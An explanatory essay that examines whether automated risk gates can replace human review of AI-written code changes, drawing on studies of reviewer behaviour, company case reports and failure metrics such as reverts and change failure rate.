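# Can automated risk scoring of AI-written code changes replace human review?

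## What a risk gate does and what code review is for

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. The author submits a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code edits that joins the shared codebase only after checking. A colleague comments on it, asks for corrections and then approves it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the structured inspection meetings that Michael Fagan described in 1976, through open-source mailing lists, to the pull request, which the code-hosting site GitHub popularized after its launch in 2008.

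A risk gate is a rule for deciding whether a change needs human review. It uses a risk score, often together with other checks. The score is a numerical estimate of how likely the change is to cause a defined failure after it merges (joins the codebase). A change that passes the gate can receive automatic approval and merge without human review.

### More code than people can read

Interest in such gates comes mostly from the growing volume of code to review. Meta calls a pull request a diff and merging "landing". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose 105.9% in a year, while diffs per developer per month rose 51%. It attributes over 80% of the rise in diffs per developer to agentic AI, meaning language models that carry out coding tasks on their own. If both figures covered the same diffs,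 each developer would now be producing about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups at Meta had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

Salesforce ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati, 2026) reports that code volume grew by about 30% and pull requests regularly passed 20 files and 1,000 lines. For comparison, the code review chapter of Google's book *Software Engineering at Google* advises keeping small changes to about 200 lines. Salesforce was most worried about the largest pull requests, where review time levelled off or even dropped. Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with them.

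Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not be enough. Newman, Bird and colleagues (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with review had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty than others, and slightly more on one measure, probably because developers with heavy review loads are more likely to use the tools. Monperrus (*The End of Code Review*, 2026) makes the radical argument that requiring human review of AI-written code is a dead end, because the queue grows as fast as agents write code and reviewers start approving changes without examining them enough to find faults. The argument draws on existing studies, with no new experiment, and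 Monperrus still keeps human approval for high-risk changes.

### One change, from submission to production

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to make a shop's checkout page retry failed calls to the payment service. The agent edits four files, writes two tests and opens a pull request.

First, a server builds the program, runs automated tests and scans the code for known faults and leaked passwords. According to GitHub's documentation, when its Copilot agent pushes a change, a person must by default approve the test workflows before they run, because the workflows may have access to secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this requirement (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

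Review comes between the test results and the merge. A risk gate at this stage either approves the change or sends it to a human. On GitHub, the developer who gave Copilot the task cannot supply a required approval for the result, so a second person has to. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that also lets an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer count toward the number a repository requires. The setting is off by default and still in public preview.

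In AWS's *Application Pipeline*, a reference design from Amazon's cloud business, merged code passes through a test environment and then a production-like one before it reaches customers. It is released in waves, for example to a few geographic regions first, with a pause to watch its behaviour before the next wave. Ideally the deployment rolls back automatically when error rates cross a set limit. The design also includes a manual approval just before production, so a person may still check a release containing a pull request that nobody read before merging, though that person does not necessarily read the code.

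If something goes wrong later, engineers can submit a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one. At Google they can create one in seconds, but it still needs review. It also sometimes breaks the work of other teams that already depend on the new code.

The case for skipping review relies on monitoring and reverts, but these limit the harm from an unread change only when monitoring can detect the failure and a revert can undo it. The checkout change could fail without meeting either condition. Suppose the payment service sometimes completes a charge but fails to confirm it, and the new code then charges the customer a second time. Each call eventually succeeds, so no error rate rises and the staged release continues. Reverting the code stops the double charges but doesn't refund them.

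### What is inside the gate

Gates usually combine several components, only one of which is properly called a "score". Meta's gate, RADAR, has all the main kinds of component.

One is a statistical model, Meta's Diff Risk Score (DRS), which predicts how likely a diff is to cause a production incident, a failure in the running service serious enough for the company to record formally. The gate ranks diffs by score. At a threshold of P5, only the least risky 5% qualify, and at P50, the least risky half do. Such a model produces a number without a diagnosis, so a high score on the checkout change would be a reason to look at it but wouldn't identify the double charging.

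Fixed rules apply regardless of a change's risk score. Meta's gate excludes code that falls under SOX, the American law on financial reporting, along with files on a blocklist and human-written diffs that a reviewer has already rejected. It also caps how many diffs certain automated sources may land per day. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 18% had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests over a certain size or complexity. A rule protecting the payments directory would send the checkout change to a person whatever its score. Rules need no training data, but they cover only the dangers somebody thought of in advance.

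The remaining component is an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the change itself. Meta's version sorts the edits in a diff into safe categories, such as dead code removal, logging or formatting, and risk signals, such as logic errors or security holes. It accepts a diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no risk signals. Adams and colleagues included it because checks on file paths and metadata cannot determine what code does. An AI reviewer might well spot that repeating a payment call is dangerous, but it might also miss the problem and approve the change without indicating any doubt, a weakness Monperrus concedes.

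Public claims don't distinguish between these components. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (2026), a web-hosting company's account of its own gate, describes a "risk classification" that took about three weeks of prompt iteration. A language model therefore produces the classification, and Vercel tuned it to match the company's own assessment of risk. Even at Meta, some automatic approvals depend little or not at all on the risk score. One organization there set its threshold for bot-written diffs so loosely that approval effectively depended on the AI reviewer alone. Certain fully specified mechanical edits skip both the score and the AI reviewer, because engineers have vetted the transformation once for all its uses. Evaluating a claim that "risk scoring" replaced review therefore requires knowing which component approved the changes.

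### Four meanings of "replace review"

The same score can take over very different amounts of a reviewer's work.

1. It informs the reviewer. A person still reads every change, with a label or a number beside it. Unless an administrator turns approvals on, GitHub's AI reviewer works this way: it posts an assessment of whether the change looks ready, and the assessment has no effect on merging. Salesforce's system, Prizm, also stops here, surfacing risks and grouping related edits for the people who approve.

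2. It routes their attention. Every change still gets a human approval, but the risky ones go to the expert or get the slow reading. Google sends low-risk machine-generated changes to designated reviewers who hold approval rights over the entire codebase, and asks engineers with local knowledge to look at the risky ones. Many developers do this informally already. In the Newman survey 36% said they assess risk to decide how much attention a pull request deserves.

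3. It postpones review. Meta lets qualifying human-written diffs land immediately on condition of deferred review, human review that takes place after the merge.

4. It waives review. Meta puts the diffs that qualified for deferral through stricter criteria, and those that pass need no human review at all. Diffs from approved bots can land the same way, after a delay during which a person may still reject them.

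Adams and colleagues describe their work as a shift from using risk models for information to using them for action. The shift happens between routing and postponing. Before it, a mistaken score only misdirects some attention, because a person still checks the change before it is merged, but afterward a mistaken score lets a faulty change through. Vercel made the shift in stages. Its gate first recorded classifications without acting on them, which is close to what engineers call shadow mode. Then the labels appeared on every pull request, where engineers could dispute them, and finally the gate began approving low-risk changes by itself.

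### The jobs a reviewer does

Whether a risk score can replace a reviewer depends on what the reviewer does. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports a survey of 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft. Finding defects was the top reason to review for 44% of them, and improving the code's readability and consistency was the top reason for 39%. Finding better solutions, transferring knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership ranked lower. Yet only 14% of the 570 real review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified concerned defects. Google says it values review less for checking correctness than for checking whether other engineers can understand the change, now and as the codebase grows.

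Finding defects is the job in code review that a failure-predicting score can partly take over. The score can identify changes where looking for a bug is unlikely to be worthwhile, which is a reasonable ground for not looking, but it cannot find bugs itself.

Code review also checks design. At Google, a change needs approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, and owners tend to consider whether the code will be easy to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. A clumsy design may run for years without an incident, so a model that learns from incidents is unlikely to flag it. Monperrus argues that architecture belongs in design documents and separate design reviews, and that reading individual changes never protected it well. That is a fair point for teams that hold such reviews, but Newman and colleagues found that developers now discuss design with reviewers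 less before submitting code, and some interviewees described settling design and code in a single pull request. On those teams, waiving code review would also remove the design check.

Google's reviewers also have to consider whether a change is necessary, and AI has made this more pressing. Of the developers who answered Newman's question on the subject, 56% said they spend more effort than before verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed. A risk score doesn't help with this and can even mislead, because a tidy, well-tested feature that nobody needs would get a low score.

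Review also spreads knowledge. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a finding that information can reach up to 85% of the participating developers after an average of three reviews. This benefit is lost when nobody reads a change, though the loss is small when the change deletes dead code. Adams and colleagues call the trade-off at Meta "currently favorable" because the diffs their gate handles differ from those people usually review. They cite a network analysis for this without giving its figures, and warn that the balance may shift as the gate covers more diffs. Human review is losing some of this value anyway. In Newman's survey, 62% of respondents said their exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring than they used to.

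The last job of code review is to record who is accountable. An approval adds the reviewer's name to the author's, but a risk score can't be held accountable. An organization can, however, assign that responsibility to other people. Benjamin Stark of the software vendor Ona describes a gate that keeps the AI reviewer's comment in version control with the identity of the engineer who merged the code. The company's head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the gate's criteria, prompt or underlying model. The engineer is then accountable for the merge and the head of product design and engineering for the policy, though neither has necessarily read the code.

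So a score could replace human review for only one of its five jobs, and only on changes that are unlikely to fail. Reviewing those changes after the merge suits them better than it first appears, because the score covers the part of review that has to happen before the merge. A later review can still teach people and catch a poor design, if somebody does it.

Even for defects, the decision to skip review depends on both the risk score and how many faults reviewers stop. Suppose people reviewed 10,000 changes with low scores, and 10 incidents followed from faults they missed. If reviewers stop a fraction *r* of the faulty changes they see, then 10 / (1 − *r*) changes were faulty to begin with, and merging them all unread would add 10*r* / (1 − *r*) incidents. That is 2.5 more incidents if reviewers stop one fault in five, which many companies would accept for 10,000 fewer reviews, but 40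 more if they stop four in five. The scores are the same in both cases, so a company can tell which applies only by measuring how many faults its reviewers stop.

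## Measuring the human review that would be replaced

Most research on code review doesn't measure *r*, the fraction of faulty changes that reviewers stop. It usually measures comments, approvals or later defects, because software teams already record those.

### What studies counted before AI agents

Two studies at Microsoft counted how many review comments were about defects. Bacchelli and Bird sampled 200 random discussion threads with at least two comments each and classed 14% of the comments as being about defects, mainly small, low-level logic errors. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported that about 15% of comments indicated a possible defect and at least half were about maintainability.

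Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that neither figure is a detection rate. Suppose reviewers write 1,000 comments, 150 of them about possible defects, and 60 of those stop a real failure. If 15 other faults in the same changes reach production, the reviewers stopped 60 of 75, or 80%. If 240 reach production, they stopped 20%. The share of comments about defects is 15% in both cases. To estimate *r* from its records, a company has to count the faults its reviewers missed as well as the ones they caught, and even that count leaves out faults nobody has noticed yet.

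Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never looked at that part of the codebase before. By the reviewer's third look at the same code, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. Comments were also noticeably less useful on changes that touched 20 or more files, a size that Salesforce's pull requests now regularly exceed. A company should therefore expect *r* to differ between teams and between kinds of change, and a single average could hide where review helps most.

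*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) examined how post-release defects in components of three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK) related to review coverage, the proportion of changes that anyone reviewed, and participation, how involved the reviewers were. It estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects in a component and low participation with up to five. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) added reviewers' expertise and found that it was also linked to quality. These are correlations, and poorly reviewed components may be neglected in other ways too. Still, the larger figure for participation suggests that a reviewer's engagement with a change matters more than a recorded approval.

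Experimenters can measure detection directly by planting errors in code and counting how many the reviewers report. In 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared code reading with testing on programs whose faults they already knew. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a recent experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision that was sometimes wrong. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference. More complex code led developers to accept more of the wrong revisions. Detection therefore depends on the code as well as the reviewer, so a company can't use the rate from a short exercise as *r* for its own review queue.

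### Four hundred reviewers of agent code

The best-known evidence that people are reviewing AI-written changes less carefully comes from public projects on GitHub. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more pull requests submitted by AI agents to repositories with at least 100 stars. Their 11,429 reviews of these pull requests span about seven months of 2025.

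The study compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, approvals rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

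Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that people who have approved many harmless changes stop checking the next one carefully. The rival explanation is that reviewers learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust.

Some of the study's checks rule out simpler explanations. The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller changes. They also weren't becoming more lenient in general, because their approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The approval rate for agent pull requests was 30.7% in January, but by June it was about 10 points higher than the rate for human-written ones.

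For each reviewer, Yu and colleagues also tried to predict approval from the number of agent reviews the reviewer had done so far and the calendar date. Nearly all the predictive power came from the number of reviews, which counts against the idea that approvals rose because the agents improved from month to month. But this check shows less than it seems to, because the same pattern would appear if reviewers learned through experience that an agent was reliable, or if reviewers who also set the agent's tasks learned to give it better instructions.

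The main evidence for habituation is the drop in comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more while inspecting just as closely. However, GitHub records each review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment, and the last two usually come with written remarks. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will therefore approve more and write less, however closely they read. Comments per approval would be a better test, and a count of missed faults would be better still. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code over time, and that rising approval would be rational if it improved. The longer wait doesn't help distinguish habituation from justified trust, because it includes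 the time a pull request spent in the queue.

Reviewers probably stop fewer faults in agent code than they used to, either because agents have become more reliable or because reviewers have become careless. In both cases, waiving review would let few additional faults through. But if reviewers have become careless, faults are already getting through, and the company needs a better check whether or not it adopts a gate.

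Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in another public collection of agent pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the steady rate for human-written changes. Both results can be true, since this one concerns whether anyone reviewed a change and the earlier one concerns how frequent reviewers behaved.

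Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such findings can reverse depending on reasonable choices about what to count. In their data, 40.1% of agent pull requests had no reviewer except the developer who had invoked the agent. The rate of independent review for agent changes is above the human rate if that developer counts as a reviewer, and below it if they count as the author. A company measuring its own reviews has to make the same choice. Counting the developer as the author is safer and matches GitHub's rule that they can't supply a required approval.

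### A company that doubled its output

Private company data can also show what happened after the merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an anonymous mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

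The company roughly reached its target after ten months, but the load per reviewer doubled. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human reviews also included written comments less often. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a comment-free approval stayed at about half. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved most of the extra work without comment. Because the volume of pull requests had tripled, the number without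 a written human review comment grew about fourfold (0.79 × 3.1 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 4.0).

Yet the outcomes that He and colleagues could measure barely changed. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes more often. In the week after merging one, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another change, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The researchers used new features as a placebo outcome, since they should increase when an author is busy but not because of defects. When they estimated the gap between fixes and features directly, it was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after 14, neither distinguishable from zero.

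He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't show that the lost human review had been doing nothing, because AI review spread over the same months and may have caught some of what people no longer did. The data don't cover production incidents. The test for follow-up fixes counts only those by the original author and can't distinguish repairs to the earlier change from unrelated fixes. He and colleagues also estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. This suggests quality may have fallen, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones.

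The company's reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written changes for quick approval. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. This fits overload better than growing trust in AI, because reviewers had less attention for everything but gave AI-written changes slightly more of it than the rest.

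The company's speed figures could also mislead someone evaluating a gate. The 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a commented human review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes skipped this slower review.

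### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

Survey results from October 2026 give a very different impression of how people treat AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and 64.9% of respondents reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what appears to be the same survey, so the two papers are best treated as one piece of evidence.

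| Share of respondents who | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| have high or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| most often approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| most often approve because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| block approval when they can't verify part of a change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| would probably accept a documentation update that passes its tests, with no further explanation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
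| would probably accept a refactor (a rewrite meant to leave behaviour unchanged) on the same terms | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| would probably accept a security-sensitive change on the same terms | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Respondents were far less willing to trust a claim that a refactor changes nothing when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. This matters for gate design because such refactors look like natural candidates for automatic approval. Rahman and colleagues caution that the gaps in the last three rows are upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second, and it asked about additional *human* explanation, which may have prompted people to want some.

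People who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests showed only a slightly smaller trust gap, and the statistical support for that difference was marginal. If experience made reviewers complacent or taught them that agents were reliable, the pattern might be clearer. But the survey compared different people at one moment, rather than following the same people over time as Yu and colleagues did.

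A reviewer may believe that AI-written code needs more scrutiny and still approve the fifteenth pull request of the day without comment. Agarwal and colleagues gathered their 3,100 opinions from blogs and Reddit threads, and the writers often describe this happening. One says that an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint (a planning period, typically two weeks) will skim them. Others say that polished, conventional-looking code lowers a reviewer's guard. These are opinions, some from vendors, but they suggest that reviews may get shallower as load rises, which a company can check in its own data.

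Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review agents' actions carefully, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey published in November, asked developers about the actions that coding agents request permission to perform. Of 202 respondents, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents produce. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant.

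Surveys of this kind can tell a company what its reviewers think they ought to check. They can't supply *r*.

### Measuring rubber-stamping locally

Since published figures don't transfer to other companies, a company has to check its own reviews for rubber-stamping, which is approval without enough examination to find a fault. It first needs to separate human activity from bot activity. At the company He and colleagues studied, bots produced about 38% of review records and about half of all comments, so counting them as human would make human review look much more active than it was.

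The easiest measure is time to approval relative to the size of the change. If a reviewer approves an 800-line change 45 seconds after opening it, they haven't read it in that time. Across many pull requests, approval time should rise with size, and a flat line suggests that people aren't reading the large ones. Salesforce drew that conclusion when its review times levelled off. Timing should start when the reviewer opens the change, if the review tool records that. Starting when the author submits the change mostly measures time in the queue, and would have made the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data look more thorough even as they left fewer comments. Even when measured well, approval time is only good for catching the worst cases, because a long interval may include a break and a short one may follow an hour of working on the code together.

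Comment-free approvals are just as easy to count but harder to interpret. About half the pull requests at He and colleagues' company had only a comment-free approval before the AI surge, and a good small change may need no comments, so the rate alone proves little. The trend is more informative, especially for the same reviewer and changes of similar size and risk. If a reviewer's comments disappear as their load doubles, overload is a likely cause. Counting comments also rewards trivial ones, and a team that knows about the measure can improve its score by writing "nice" on every change.

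Both measures assume that a person was behind the approval. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, shows how that assumption can fail. AI agents did review work behind approvals from both the lead's account and the engineers' accounts, although one engineer said they checked the agents' findings. After the startup applied its approval rule to every account, reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests, up from 2.7%. According to the study, this shows that some reviews raised objections, but not how closely anyone read the code.

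The same startup is also an example of how approval records can hide good reviewing. One engineer ran an agent-built change locally and found a test that failed in three runs out of five, although the automated checks had passed. The same engineer also approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. The platform logged both as ordinary approvals, and both merged without the fix. A company estimating *r* should count both pull requests as misses even though the reviewer found the fault, because *r* depends on whether the faulty change was stopped.

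Planting faults is the only one of these methods that estimates *r* itself. A small team takes faults like those behind past incidents, puts them into otherwise ordinary pull requests and sends these through the normal queue. A hidden block prevents any of them from merging. The estimate of *r* is the share that reviewers reject or correct. For a decision about a gate, the faults have to go into changes that would score as low-risk, because the gate would remove human review of those changes, and reviewers may well read them less carefully than the rest.

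The estimate will be rough. If reviewers stop 25 of 50 planted faults, *r* is probably between 36% and 64%. In the earlier example of 10,000 low-score changes and 10 incidents, removing review would then add between about 6 and 18 incidents. That range could still be enough for a decision if the company would accept 18 more incidents, or couldn't accept 6.

Planted faults have other weaknesses. Obvious ones make reviewers look better than they are. As news of the test spreads, reviewers who suspect they are being tested read more carefully for a while. Some will resent being tested, so it makes sense to announce the programme in advance, report results by team and keep them out of performance reviews. The method also doesn't measure whether reviewers understand what they approve, which is the purpose of comprehension audits. If reviewers' workload is doubling, the result goes out of date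 quickly.

### How expecting a reader affects authors

All these measures start when the author submits the change, so they may miss an earlier effect of review. An author who expects a colleague to read the code may check it more carefully first, and an approval without comments could mean that the prospect of review had already led the author to fix the problems. Even if most approvals have no comments and most planted faults get through, it doesn't follow that review is a formality that can be dropped without loss.

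AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* provides suggestive evidence for this. In about 15% of the reviews in that study, authors had annotated their changes for the reviewer beforehand, and those reviews turned up hardly any defects. Perhaps the authors found their own mistakes while explaining the code. But the figures count only what reviewers found, so they don't show whether this happened or the explanations steered reviewers away from defects that were still there.

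When an AI agent writes a change, the person who assigned the task and decides whether the work is ready to submit is responsible for the care an author would normally take. That person may check the change less carefully, or not at all, if nobody else is going to read it.

The earlier calculation of added incidents assumed that authors would submit the same number of faulty changes with or without review. In the example where reviewers stopped one fault in five, authors submitted 12.5 faulty changes, and merging them all unread added 2.5 incidents to the existing 10. If authors who expect no review submit 20% more faulty changes, the total becomes 15 and the increase doubles to 5. Even if reviewers had stopped no faults, 20% more faulty changes would add 2 incidents.

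Running a gate in shadow mode won't show how much of review's value comes from authors knowing that someone will look, because they still expect a human reviewer. A company could measure this by randomly choosing which low-risk changes a person will review, telling each author the choice before they submit, and comparing the faults present at submission in the two groups.

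## Choosing which failures to count

A company has to decide what counts as a fault before it can compare the faults that get past a gate with those that get past reviewers. Suppose a customer complains about a double charge three weeks after a checkout change merges, and an engineer fixes the retry code that caused it without reverting the change. If a gate approved the change, that approval is a failure if the company counts bug fixes but not if it counts only reverts. If the company counts production incidents, the approval is a failure only if somebody thought the double charge was serious enough to file one.

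People can therefore check a claim that the gate is safe only if it specifies the failure, the period and the group of changes. An example is "Fewer than one in 1,000 of the changes it approved caused a recorded production incident within 30 days."

### Seven measures and their blind spots

| Measure | Where the record comes from | Usual delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts | The code repository | Hours to days | Faults that engineers repair with new code |
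| Rollbacks | The deployment system, when it restores the previous release | Minutes to hours | Faults that set off no alarm, and which change was to blame |
| Production incidents | Reports that staff file about serious failures | Minutes to weeks | Minor failures, and serious ones that nobody files |
| Change failure rate | Deployment logs matched with rollbacks and urgent fixes, or a survey | Hours to days | Slow failures, and how bad each failure was |
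| Later bug fixes | Pull requests or tickets that engineers label as fixes | Days to months | Bugs that nobody reports or bothers to repair |
| Security flaws | Scanners, outside researchers and attacks | Immediately to years | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Maintenance cost | No single record, only signs such as slow later work or warnings from code-analysis tools | Months to years | Most of the link to any one change |

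Unlike a revert, a rollback puts an older version of the whole program back into service, which removes every change in the newer release. Rollbacks are the fastest signal on the list, but they only show which release failed, not which change caused the failure.

Production incidents come closest to the harm a company cares about. But they are rare, so a gate may run for months before there are enough to judge it by, and the count depends on how serious a problem must be before the company files a report. Bug fixes are far more common, but they include everything from a misaligned button to lost data. Counting them also makes a team that promptly repairs small bugs look worse than one that ignores them.

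The number of security flaws a company finds depends on how thoroughly it looks. If it buys a better scanner in March, the count goes up in March, even though developers may have introduced most of the flaws years earlier.

### One thousand changes, three failure rates

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a month and tracks each for 30 days. An automated gate approves 600, and people review the other 400.

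| Outcome within 30 days | All 1,000 | 600 approved automatically | 400 reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers reverted the change | 12 (1.2%) | 3 (0.5%) | 9 (2.3%) |
| Engineers traced a production incident to it | 6 (0.6%) | 1 (0.2%) | 5 (1.3%) |
| Engineers fixed a bug in it with new code | 40 (4.0%) | 30 (5.0%) | 10 (2.5%) |

The overall failure rate is 0.6%, 1.2% or 4.0%, depending on the measure. Which group did better also depends on the measure. The automatically approved changes did better on reverts and incidents, but they needed bug fixes twice as often. This could easily happen with low-risk code, where bugs are seldom serious enough to lead to a revert or a declared incident. Neither comparison is a fair test of the gate, because it selected the easier changes for automatic approval. Still, a company that reported only reverts and incidents would miss the extra bugs.

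The three rows also overlap. If engineers reverted three of the six incident-causing changes and patched the other three, and four of the 12 reverted changes had nothing wrong with them, then 40 + 12 − 4 = 48 changes are known to be faulty. That is 4.8%, which is higher than any of the three rates. The table also omits a double charge that a customer reports on day 45.

### Deciding which change caused a failure

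During an outage, engineers often revert the last few changes at once, before working out which one caused it, so some of the reverted changes are harmless. Unless somebody corrects the record afterwards, all of them count as failures. A company can limit this by asking for a reason with every revert, such as "faulty", "precaution" or "no longer wanted". It can also check whether the same change was merged again later. If it was merged unaltered and caused no trouble, it was probably harmless the first time.

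Patching forward, which means repairing a fault with new code instead of reverting the original change, creates the opposite error. Engineers do this when a revert would be awkward, for instance because the change has already converted stored data or other teams have built on it. Coding agents probably make it more common because they make fixes quicker to write. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, while bug-fix pull requests grew faster than pull requests overall. A shift from reverting to patching would produce that pattern, although the data can't confirm it. A gate evaluation that counts only reverts could therefore show an improvement because repair habits changed.

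A failure is harder to attribute when many changes ship together. Suppose a release contains 20 changes, 12 approved by the gate and eight by people. The service breaks, and rolling back the whole release restores it without showing which change was at fault. The company could blame all 20 changes, but that would count one failure as 20. It could instead divide the blame equally, giving the gate 0.6 of a failure and the reviewers 0.4. This keeps the total right, but both failure rates within the release come out at 5% (0.6 ÷ 12 and 0.4 ÷ 8), so they can't show which kind of approval works better.

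A failure gives a useful answer only when it is traced to a specific change. Engineers can test the release with half of its changes removed, see whether the failure persists, and keep halving the group of possible causes. With 20 changes, this takes about five rounds. This method works poorly when two changes fail only in combination, or when a new change exposes a fault that has been in the code for years. In the second case, engineers blame the new change because removing it makes the failure go away.

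The people involved may also be wrong about whether their change caused a failure. An engineer writing for LeadDev describes a team that insisted it couldn't have caused an outage, but rolling back its deployment restored the service at once. The engineer isn't sure the team ever explained why. If the company had relied on asking each team whether its change was responsible, it would have recorded no cause for the outage.

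### Change failure rate and how volume dilutes it

Change failure rate is the measure executives are most likely to have seen. It comes from DORA (originally DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud that has surveyed software teams since 2014. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines the rate as the proportion of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback or an urgent fix. Rework rate is the proportion of deployments that are unplanned and result from a production incident. DORA groups the two as measures of instability.

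Even with these definitions, two companies could follow DORA faithfully and calculate different rework rates. The rework question in the survey behind DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) covered unplanned deployments "to address a user-facing bug", which includes many problems too small to be incidents.

According to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026), DORA added rework rate in 2024 to test its idea that change failure rate was a proxy for how much rework a team has to do. The year before, it had narrowed its measure of recovery time to failures caused by a software change, which excluded events such as a data centre outage. Anyone evaluating a gate should also exclude such events, since code review can't prevent them.

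Both rates are measured per deployment, and a deployment can contain many pull requests. If a deployment contains 20 pull requests, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a failure, the chance that the deployment fails is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. In the 2025 survey, 36.2% of respondents reported a change failure rate of 8% or lower and 62.2% reported 16% or lower, so the median answer was between 8% and 16%. A vendor could make a gate with a failure rate of 0.5% per pull request look many times better than the industry by comparing it with that range, even though the two figures may describe the same performance.

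The rate also falls when a company ships more harmless changes. Suppose a team deploys 1,000 changes in a quarter, one at a time, and 20 of them fail. Its change failure rate is 2%. Next quarter, the team's other work again produces 1,000 changes and 20 failures, but its agents also submit 1,000 small changes that correct comments and delete dead code, none of which fails. The rate is now 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%, even though customers have had as many failures as in the previous quarter.

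Growth on this scale is now common. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the rise in merged changes led Spotify to review its quality controls, including testing and its ability to roll changes back. The newsletter interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. If a company merges twelve times as many changes and has six times as many failures, it can still report that its failure rate has halved.

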